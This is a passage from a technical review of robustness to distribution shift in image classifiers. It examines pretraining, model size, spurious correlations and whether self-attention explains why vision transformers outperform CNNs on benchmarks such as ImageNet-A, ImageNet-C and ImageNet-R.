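About half of the out-of-distribution gain from pretraining came from one of the eight test sets, photographs of clothes that nobody is wearing, where the score rose from 50.5 to 63.0. Scores barely rose on the hardest shifts, from 39.4 to 40.0 for clothes that appear small in the picture and from 41.2 to 43.0 for heavily hidden clothes.

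The result is hard to interpret because DeepFashion Remixed differs from the other test sets in its task as well as its shifts. Co-author Basart reports in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to multi-label tasks, where a picture can have several correct labels. The changes may have failed because they don't help with size and occlusion, or because they don't help with this kind of task. A single-label test with the same shifts would separate the two explanations.

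### ImageNet-A and its weak baseline

Pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%. This fivefold increase is misleading because the test set was built from images that two other ResNet-50s misclassified. The baseline is a newly trained ResNet-50, so it doesn't score zero, but it shares most of their weaknesses.

Older networks show how far the filter lowers the baseline. Taori and colleagues report that VGG-16 gets about 72% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. But on ImageNet-A, VGG-16 scores 2.6%, slightly more than ResNet-50. AlexNet, which is far weaker than either, still gets 1.8%.

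Comparisons that leave out the plain ResNet-50 are more reliable. ResNet-152 scored 6.1% and ResNet-101 scored 4.7%, so size still helped, but by less than the full table suggests. Adding SE raised ResNet-101 to 8.6% and ResNet-152 to 9.4%, whereas it lowered scores on ImageNet-R.

More data did not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, and it reached only 1.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A. They also fine-tuned the baseline on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining photographs stayed below 2%.

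Changing the architecture helped more. Res2Net-50, which replaces the building blocks of ResNet-50 with ones that combine features at several scales, scored 14.6%, more than ImageNet-21K pretraining achieved. Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%. The paper concludes that better architectures are a promising way to improve robustness.

DeiT, the vision transformer, scored 7.3%, 19.1% and 28.2% in its three sizes. The middle one has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50 and beat it by 4.5 points, but its training included Mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup alone had raised a ResNet-50 from 2.2% to 6.6%, a gain of 4.4 points. The two gains needn't add up so neatly in another network, but augmentation could account for the whole of DeiT's lead. (These scores are from 2021 or earlier, and later pretrained models do far better.)

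### The plus-and-minus summary

Hendrycks and colleagues summarize all this in a table of pluses and minuses, which they call "highly simplified". A plus means there is evidence that the change helps, while a minus means there is either evidence against it or no evidence.

| Change | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
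| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
| Self-attention (SE, CBAM) | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

No row has a plus in every column, which supports their conclusion that none of the methods improves robustness consistently. They recommend testing new methods on several shifts at once.

The researchers didn't assign every plus and minus by the same standard. On DeepFashion Remixed, they gave pretraining a minus despite a 3.2-point gain in OOD score, because the ID score rose just as much. On Real Blurry Images, they gave CBAM a plus for a 2.2-point gain, although they had no ID score for the same 100 classes to compare it with. If they had judged every column by the raw OOD score, pretraining would have earned a plus in almost all of them.

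Google allowed each copy of the shopfront dataset to exist for only 30 days, so the researchers tested only data augmentation on it. The shopfront column is therefore empty for larger models, pretraining and self-attention. The best augmentation method, AugMix, which applies random mixtures of simple image operations, lowered the error on French shopfronts from 56.7% to 55.4%. The researchers conclude that larger models and data augmentation "helped little for geographic shifts", but they did not test larger models on geographic shifts.

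Most rows are also based on very few networks. Pretraining was tested with one ResNet-50 and the Instagram model, and self-attention with one CBAM network and a handful of SE networks. Size has the best support because it was tested in several families of CNN, though even the largest networks in the main comparisons have fewer than 100 million parameters.

The researchers suggest that larger models and data augmentation reduce texture bias, the tendency of CNNs to recognise objects more by surface texture than by shape. This would explain why both help with drawings and toys, whose textures differ from those in photographs. The explanation is a reasonable guess for augmentation, which often distorts textures. For model size, it is only an inference from the scores, because these experiments did not measure how much each network relied on texture.

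### Do synthetic tests predict natural robustness?

Two of the columns with the most pluses involve blur or other corruptions, so the value of the summary depends partly on whether robustness to the corruptions in ImageNet-C predicts robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had argued in an early version of their paper, from late 2019, that it predicts little. Among models that used a robustness technique or extra data, they found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

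Hendrycks and colleagues found that every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs, and that models ranked similarly on real and artificial blur. But the gains were much smaller on real blur. Their best augmentation method lowered ResNet-50's error on artificial blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, and on real blur by 7 points, from 58.7% to 51.7%.

Second, augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, whose pictures are unaltered. The researchers' method, DeepAugment, passes each training image through a network built to compress or sharpen pictures, while randomly damaging that network's weights and internal signals. This produces a distorted picture of the same object. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Error on ordinary photographs barely changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after), so better ordinary accuracy can't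 explain the gain.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own collection. They confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R, where the combined method put ResNet-50 10.2 points above the trend line, but found that it brought no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Across all techniques, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-R, at 0.35, but the correlation rose to 0.76 when they left out adversarially trained models and models trained on extra data.

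The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements. Augmentation that helps with corruptions also helps with real blur and artwork, but not with new photographs of ordinary objects. Hendrycks's group goes too far in calling its results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The results cover only two natural shifts, and one of them, real blur, is the direct counterpart of a corruption in ImageNet-C. The claim that robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't transfer to natural ones is also too broad if it includes ImageNet-R.

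ImageNet-V2 may contain too little distribution shift to serve well as the main test of natural robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that most of the 11-to-14-point accuracy loss on it comes from statistical bias in how its makers selected the pictures, and that correcting for this leaves only 3.6 points for any technique to recover. But DeepAugment also didn't help on ObjectNet, which causes a much larger loss.

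Even when results on two tests are correlated, training for one may not help on the other. In an example from Taori and colleagues, a model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1% accuracy on test images with altered saturation, while an ordinary model lost 12%. On neighbouring video frames, the first model lost 18% and the ordinary model lost 19%.

The choice of corruptions also matters. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) compared 40 corruptions in pairs, training one network on each corruption and testing how much that training helped with the other. They used the results to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the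 same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

They then built thousands of small synthetic benchmarks at random and compared them with natural test sets. Benchmarks that drew on more groups of corruptions correlated slightly better with the natural sets. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation with ImageNet-R was 0.64 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.68 when they came from all six groups. With ImageNet-V2, the figures were 0.69 and 0.75.

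These correlations are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori's group found, probably in part because of the measure. Laugros and colleagues use the ID/OOD gap, which shrinks on both kinds of test when a model simply gets more accurate. They say their models have comparable ID accuracy, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a pretrained ResNeXt-101, which differ by roughly ten points or more on ImageNet.

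## Does making a vision model larger make it more robust?

Larger vision models usually classify more shifted images correctly if they are pretrained on enough data. They also often lose less accuracy under shift. There is much less evidence that size improves effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts.

A model can improve in OOD accuracy and narrow the gap between its ID and OOD accuracy without gaining effective robustness. On the line from the earlier worked example, going from 80% to 85% ID accuracy raises OOD accuracy by 8.1 points and narrows the gap by 3.1 points, but effective robustness stays at zero. Much of ResNet-152's advantage over ResNet-50 in Hendrycks's experiments could be of this kind.

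### Size and data in convolutional networks

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021) varied model size and the amount of data separately. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide. They pretrained both networks on 1 million to all 13 million images of ImageNet-21K, for 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. Then they fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on several distribution shifts.

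With the same data and number of training steps, the larger network made 5–20% fewer errors. These reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers an error rate of 60% to 54%. The benefit of size generally grew with more data and longer training, but after very long training on only part of ImageNet-21K, a larger network could make more errors, probably because it overfitted.

To test the effect of data at a fixed model size, the researchers compared ResNet-101x3 trained on 1 million images for 112,000 steps with the same model trained on 13 million images for 1.12 million steps. Errors fell by 20–30%. Training length changed along with the data, but more data also helped when the number of steps stayed the same. The larger reduction doesn't prove that data matter more than model size, because thirteen times the data and ten times the training is a bigger change than one step up in network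 size.

Djolonga and colleagues also examined 39 existing models, and the largest networks in the study have 900 million parameters. They report that scaling up models and data together improved OOD accuracy much more than ImageNet accuracy, which barely rose. This supports the claims about higher OOD accuracy and a smaller gap, but it doesn't establish effective robustness because they fitted no baseline trend. Most of their robustness scores did little to help distinguish 12 groups of models once they knew each model's ImageNet accuracy, so OOD accuracy may largely have followed ID accuracy.

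To find out what larger models do better, the researchers built SI-Score, a set of 611,608 artificial images. They cut 614 objects out of photographs, pasted them onto plain natural backgrounds, and varied only the size, position or rotation of each object at a time. For each network, they divided the accuracy at each position by roughly the best accuracy that network reached at any position. A network that recognises objects in the centre but not near the edge scores badly on this measure, even if its overall accuracy is high.

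The larger network was less sensitive to all three changes, as were networks pretrained on more data. More data helped most with small objects, which cover 10–20% of the image. These results are more specific than a rise in average OOD accuracy, but SI-Score covers only three simple changes, and its images of pasted objects don't look much like ordinary photographs.

### Size in vision transformers

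In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with vision transformers. Plex adds two things to a standard transformer: an efficient form of ensembling, in which several slightly different versions of the network share most of their weights, and a last layer that models uncertainty in the labels. The researchers pretrained three sizes, with about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters, on JFT, which by then had grown to as many as 4 billion images. All three use the same patch size.

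Larger models were more accurate on all four ImageNet shifts plotted: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. They also gave better probabilities for the correct class, according to two other scores. Accuracy rose with model size on video frames too.

These results suggest that larger models have higher OOD accuracy, but the researchers didn't fit a trend between OOD and ID accuracy. Their other findings suggest that the gain is fairly general. Across their vision models, training loss on JFT had a correlation of −0.97 with a combined robustness score, so models that fitted the pretraining data better tended to score higher. That score includes ID tests, so it can't separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori's and Miller's groups separated the two by plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and found that networks of different sizes fell close to one line on several natural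 shifts.

### How a larger model can rely more on a shortcut

Making a model larger can also make it worse when the training data contain a spurious correlation. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The other, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The score for both is worst-group error, the highest error on any combination of label and misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background can have a low average error and still fail on that group.

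The researchers gave rare groups more weight in training, so that each group counted equally. Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error:

| Data and model | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-10 of increasing width | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, increasing number of random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
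| Simulated data, increasing number of random features | 28.5% | about 55% |

The simulation illustrates the mechanism with 3,000 training examples. The shortcut gives the right label for 2,700 of them. The core features indicate the right label in every group, but they are noisy. At the noise level the researchers chose, even the best classifier using only the core features would get about 16% of examples wrong, or roughly 480.

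An overparameterised model can get all 3,000 right by using the shortcut and memorising the 300 exceptions, or by using the core features and memorising about 480 noisy examples. Training favours the solution with less memorisation, which here is the shortcut. The memorised details don't recur in new data, so the model gets new examples from the rare groups wrong. A small model can't memorise the 300 exceptions, and the reweighting penalises errors on them heavily, so the model has to use the core features.

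Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many extra noise features, which it can use to memorise examples. Once such a model can fit all the data, training leads it to the separating weights $w$ with the smallest norm. For models that use only the shortcut or only the core feature, the norms satisfy

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

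where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the number of all examples, $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise, and the $\gamma$s are constants. The cost of the shortcut grows only with the minority, while the cost of the core feature grows with the whole dataset. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut wins. Giving the minority more weight doesn't help, because the smallest-norm solution is the same with or without the weights.

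If this account is right, balancing the data should remove the harm, and it did. When the researchers made the groups in the simulation equal in size, overparameterised models had the lowest worst-group error. On CelebA, they balanced the groups by discarding all but 3.4% of the training images, and a large model trained on what remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small model trained on all the images had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Their average errors were nearly the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Whether size hurts therefore depends on the training data as well as the model.

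### Why large pretrained models behave differently

The harm appeared only when the researchers reweighted the groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. In the Waterbirds experiment, they enlarged the model by adding random features on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, so the network that processed the images stayed the same size.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested deeper and wider networks with ordinary training, which doesn't require knowing the groups in advance. Larger networks did no worse on the rarest groups in any image experiment. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 lowered worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made little difference. Networks trained from random weights got neither better nor worse with size.

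The two papers don't contradict each other, since they trained their models differently. Pham and colleagues also found that methods that use group labels generally did better on the worst group than ordinary training. Using a larger pretrained model is therefore reasonable for someone without group labels, but it isn't a substitute for them.

The amount of pretraining data matters too. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned models of several sizes on Waterbirds, using versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K and versions pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-1K. The models included BiT, a family of CNNs based on ResNet.

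| Model | Parameters | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-21K | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, tiny | 5.6M | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| ViT, small | 21.8M | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT, base | 86.1M | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| BiT, R50x1 | 23.5M | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| BiT, R101x1 | 42.5M | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| BiT, R50x3 | 211M | 80.5% | 60.3% |

Each increase in size improved robustness when the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the largest model in each family did worse than the middle one when pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The transformers in the last column are DeiT models, which also used different data augmentation, so the pretraining data may not explain the whole difference between the two columns, although the CNNs show the same pattern.

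The small and base transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K fitted every training example in every group, yet got most of the rare test examples right. This fits Sagawa's account if pretraining makes the core features less noisy. A model that already recognises beaks and webbed feet has few examples left to memorise, so using the shortcut would barely reduce memorisation. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

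*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares many pretrained models before and after retraining only their last layer on data with balanced groups. Before retraining, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% on Waterbirds, regardless of their average accuracy. After retraining, models with higher ID accuracy generally did better on the worst group. A better model may therefore have learned the right features but not use them until its last layer is retrained.

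### What else changes with size

Larger models often receive more computation in training, which doesn't always help, as with the overfitted ResNet-101x3. A fairer comparison is between a larger model and another use of the same computation. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, each step up in size took about four times as much computation, and the larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones, both on ImageNet accuracy and on an average over many reliability tests. The benefit of size therefore didn't come only from the added computation, although that average covers much besides distribution shift.

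Image resolution is another possible confounder. Djolonga and colleagues tested their 2021 collection of models at eight resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels. Choosing the best resolution substantially raised most models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Fine-tuning at the test resolution often raised it further, but did little for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Changing the resolution usually didn't help on ImageNet-C, because its images are only 224 pixels wide. If a study tests its larger models at higher resolution, part of their apparent robustness may come from the resolution. The measured gains are a best case, because the researchers picked the resolution using the OOD test itself.

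The comparison between large and small models also depends on regularisation, which penalises large weights or otherwise limits how closely a model fits its training data. In Sagawa's experiments, stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of overparameterised models and raised their average error, but had little effect on small models. A large model with strong regularisation may therefore rely less on a shortcut than an equally large one without it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ordinary training involves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss. Some reliance can improve ID performance, so choosing the regularisation strength by ID accuracy may produce a model that still relies on the shortcut.

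### Newer model families

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are two generations of general-purpose vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. Both were trained on images without labels. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) uses them to recognise AI-generated images from generators that were not in the training data. Accuracy rose steadily from the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, which has 7 billion parameters, but extra size helped DINOv2 little. The paper concludes that size is not enough without DINOv3's improvements in training.

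Results in *DINOv3* (2025) also show how much models of similar size can differ. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using ImageNet:

| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 7B | 88.4% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| Web-DINO | 7B | 85.9% | 75.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
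| AIMv2 | 3B | 87.9% | 82.3% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18B | 87.9% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 71.9% | 33.0 |

DINOv3 and Web-DINO have the same number of parameters, but their accuracies on ImageNet-R differ by 15.5 points. EVA-CLIP is six times as large as AIMv2 and equally accurate on ImageNet. It is more accurate on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but less accurate on corrupted images. These encoders also differ in training data and methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

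The same paper reports effective robustness for object detection, where a model must find objects as well as name them, using COCO-O, a test with six kinds of shift. Systems built on a 300-million-parameter encoder scored 34.3 and 34.7, one with 1.9 billion parameters scored 34.7, and DINOv3 with 7 billion scored 36.8. An encoder 23 times as large gained only about two points, and the systems differ in other ways too.

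Two papers from 2026 suggest that larger models can be less stable. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* measures how much common changes to an image alter an encoder's output. Larger CLIP models were generally less robust by this measure, while size had a different effect in DINOv2. The output can change without changing the predicted class, so a larger model can be less robust by this measure and still have higher OOD accuracy.

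*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images, before and after changes such as rotation or added text. In larger models, more answers went from correct to wrong, but more also went from wrong to correct. Suppose 4% of answers change in each direction for a small model and 8% for a large one. Neither model's overall accuracy changes, but 16% of the large model's answers switch between right and wrong, compared with 8% of the small model's. This matters to anyone who needs the same answer from two slightly different photographs of the same thing.

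## Is self-attention the reason transformers are more robust?

Self-attention is probably not the main reason transformers are more robust. Vision transformers often beat older convolutional networks (CNNs) on shifted images, and some of that advantage remains when the two have the same size and training. But CNNs without self-attention can match transformers on most of these tests if they use other parts of the transformer's design.

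### How self-attention works

A vision transformer typically cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A self-attention layer multiplies each list by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. Stacking these lists for all patches gives the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with one row per patch. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, write the layer's output as

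$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key.

Suppose a picture of a dog has only three patches, showing an ear, some grass and the tail. To update the ear patch, the layer takes the dot product of the ear's query with each of the three keys. Say the results are 2 for the ear itself, 0 for the grass and 4 for the tail, and that $d = 4$. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 1, 0 and 2. The softmax then raises $e$ to each of these numbers and divides by the total, which turns them into weights that add up to one:

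$$\text{new ear} = 0.24\,v_{\text{ear}} + 0.09\,v_{\text{grass}} + 0.67\,v_{\text{tail}}.$$

The ear patch now carries much information about the tail, however far apart they are. The layer updates the grass and tail patches in the same way. In practice, it runs several sets of matrices, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

A convolution also computes weighted sums, but over a small neighbourhood $N(i)$ of each location $i$:

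$$y_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{j-i}\, x_j.$$

The weights $w$ depend only on where $j$ lies relative to $i$. After training, a 3×3 filter combines each location with its eight neighbours in the same proportions in every image. In self-attention, the matrices are also fixed after training, but the layer calculates new weights for each image (0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 in the example).

Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE), the module that Hendrycks and colleagues called self-attention, also depends on the input, but in a much cruder way. It averages each channel $c$ over the whole image, which has height $H$ and width $W$, and feeds the averages through two small layers to get one scaling factor per channel:

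$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} x_c(i,j), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_c(i,j) = s_c\, x_c(i,j).$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike self-attention, SE can't connect the ear to the tail. Paul and Chen cite Hendrycks's results on self-attention to help explain why transformers do well on ImageNet-A. This is a weak argument because those results came from SE.

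### Why a global view might help

A network that compares distant patches directly might rely more on shape and less on texture, which would help it recognize drawings and toys. Because the attention weights depend on the image, the network could also rely less on hidden or damaged patches.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, argue that self-attention is the reason transformers are more robust. In one experiment, they blacked out random patches of ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture gone, DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, still classified 70% of the pictures correctly. ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, classified 0.1% correctly.

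The gap is very large, but the test favours the transformer in two ways. The black squares fitted the transformer's own 16-pixel grid, so every patch was either intact or completely black, while a CNN's filters run across the edges of the squares. DeiT's standard training also includes CutMix augmentation, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, so the transformer had already been trained on partly covered objects.

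Their results on shape fit the hypothesis less well. DeiT-S relied on shape more than ResNet-50, but training the models to rely more on shape did not make either one more robust to corruptions. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose pictures keep their shapes but lose their original textures. The model came to rely on shape about as much as people do, but its corruption error rose from 54.6 to 84.0. Part of that rise may be due to dropping data augmentation. But ResNet-50 had no augmentation in either case, and its corruption error was 76.7 after training on ordinary pictures and 77.3 after training on stylised ones.

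DeiT models also kept more of their accuracy than CNNs when the researchers cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares. This robustness doesn't suggest that the models depend on overall shape, since shuffling destroys it. Naseer and colleagues attribute it to the flexibility of attention, which can draw on a useful patch wherever it is.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, tested more directly how much transformers need long-range attention. In trained transformers, they blocked attention between patches more than a set distance apart. Accuracy fell only gradually, and in most cases by less than when they blocked the same number of connections at random. They measured this only on ordinary ImageNet, so long-range attention could still matter more under distribution shift.

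On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, transformers with 32-pixel patches classified objects by shape more often than those with 16-pixel patches, although both use self-attention. A ResNet used shape most often of all the models tested, in 67.4% of pictures.

### Early comparisons with CNNs

Bhojanapalli and colleagues pretrained transformers and ResNets on ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M and compared their robustness. The transformers were generally less robust than ResNets of similar size when pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, but generally more robust when pretrained on JFT-300M, where they also gained more from being made larger.

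Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet mostly predicted which models did better under shift, so a fairer comparison pairs models that are about equally accurate on it. In each pair below, the transformer's accuracy comes first:

| Pretraining data | Transformer, ResNet | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | 77.9%, 78.0% | 52.2%, 50.2% | 21.9%, 23.0% | 7.0%, 6.3% |
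| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50x3 | 84.0%, 84.1% | 65.8%, 59.9% | 38.0%, 34.0% | 26.7%, 20.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/16, ResNet-152x4 | 85.1%, 84.8% | 70.0%, 65.3% | 40.6%, 39.7% | 28.1%, 30.0% |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16, ResNet-152x4 | 87.1%, 87.3% | 76.1%, 73.4% | 65.3%, 68.5% | 44.0%, 51.2% |

The transformer is ahead on corruptions in every pair. On artwork and ImageNet-A, it is ahead in some pairs and behind in others, and after JFT pretraining the ResNet is clearly ahead on both. There are only four pairs, and ResNet-152x4 has about three times as many parameters as ViT-L/16. Still, the transformers' advantage looks much narrower when the models being compared are matched on ordinary accuracy.

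Paul and Chen reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared ViT-L/16 with ResNet-101x3, a CNN from the BiT family, after pretraining both on ImageNet-21K. The transformer's corruption error was 45.5, against 58.3 for the CNN, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 28.1%, 4.3 times the CNN's. The two networks also used different optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights), and only the transformer trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to limit overfitting.

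The 4.3-fold advantage on ImageNet-A probably has little to do with architecture. It implies that the CNN classified about 6.5% of the images correctly, but the same design with the same pretraining got 25.0% in Bhojanapalli's experiments. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports 27.1% for it, and 53.1% after changing only how the input images were prepared.

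### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to make the comparison fair in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size, on ordinary ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, without extra pretraining. The networks reached almost the same accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9% respectively.

The first tests used deliberate attacks. After adversarial training, DeiT-S withstood a standard attack on 40.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 32.3%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that transformers use in the same role, raised its score to 40.3%, the same as DeiT-S.

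Another attack pastes small textured patches onto the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but training the ResNet with CutMix and one other kind of augmentation raised its score to 52.4%. Self-attention was therefore not the source of the transformer's advantage under either attack. The patch result also makes it more likely that CutMix explains part of the gap in Naseer's occlusion test.

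The transformer's advantage on natural and synthetic shifts was harder to remove. Bai and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the transformer's full training recipe, then searched for a better one by changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the augmentation in turn. They also tried distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C, error | Stylized ImageNet |
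|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

(An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on ImageNet-C by Hendrycks's measure, so these errors are evidently on a different scale.)

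The best recipe closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two tests. The rest of the gap was tied to the architecture. When one model was distilled from the other, the transformer was more robust than the ResNet whether it was the student or the teacher, and much more robust when it was the teacher.

The researchers also built a hybrid by feeding the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer. The hybrid was about the same size as ResNet-50 and scored 1.1 points higher than it on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized ImageNet, but it was less robust than the pure transformer. They conclude that "self-attention-like architectures" are the key to robustness under these shifts.

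The transformers' advantage on ImageNet-A depends heavily on which ResNet they are compared with, because the test was built so that ResNet-50 does badly on it. Bai's group trained for 300 passes and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which is about twice as large and equally accurate on ImageNet. DeiT-S led by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A (19.2% against 17.6%). It led by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized ImageNet.

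A larger problem is that these experiments swap one whole architecture for another. Besides using self-attention, a transformer differs from a ResNet in its first layer, activation functions, normalisation and arrangement of layers. Even the hybrid adds complete transformer blocks, which contain much more than self-attention. The results are good evidence that something in the transformer's design helps, but they can't show which part.

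### Borrowing the transformer's other parts

A year later, two of the same researchers took up this question with two others in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They modified ResNets one feature at a time, without ever adding self-attention. They trained their main models with DeiT's usual 300-pass recipe and kept computation close to DeiT-S's.

They started from four improved versions of ResNet-50 that use depth-wise convolutions. Each filter in these convolutions works on a single channel, which keeps the computation manageable even when the filters are large. All four versions were about as accurate as DeiT-S on ordinary ImageNet (79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8%) but had clearly higher errors on corrupted images. The researchers then made three changes.

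The researchers first made the CNNs cut the image into separate patches, as a vision transformer does, instead of starting with a ResNet's overlapping 7×7 filters. Patches 4 pixels wide had little effect, but patches 16 pixels wide improved every version on every shifted test.

The second change enlarged the filters from 3×3 to as much as 13×13, so that each location draws on a wider area, as in self-attention. Robustness generally improved, but the gains levelled off for the largest filters.

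The third change removed layers. Each ResNet block has three activation layers and three normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. A transformer block has fewer, and the modified ResNet block kept only one of each. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, and in one version keeping the wrong activation layer cut ordinary accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

The effects are easiest to follow in the version that ended up most robust:

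| Model | ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-C, error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Improved ResNet, before the changes | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| With 16-pixel patches only | 77.9% | 17.0% | 43.9 | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| With fewer layers only | 80.5% | 14.3% | 45.0 | 47.2% | 33.1% |
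| With fewer layers and 11×11 filters | 81.4% | 15.8% | 42.9 | 48.3% | 33.8% |
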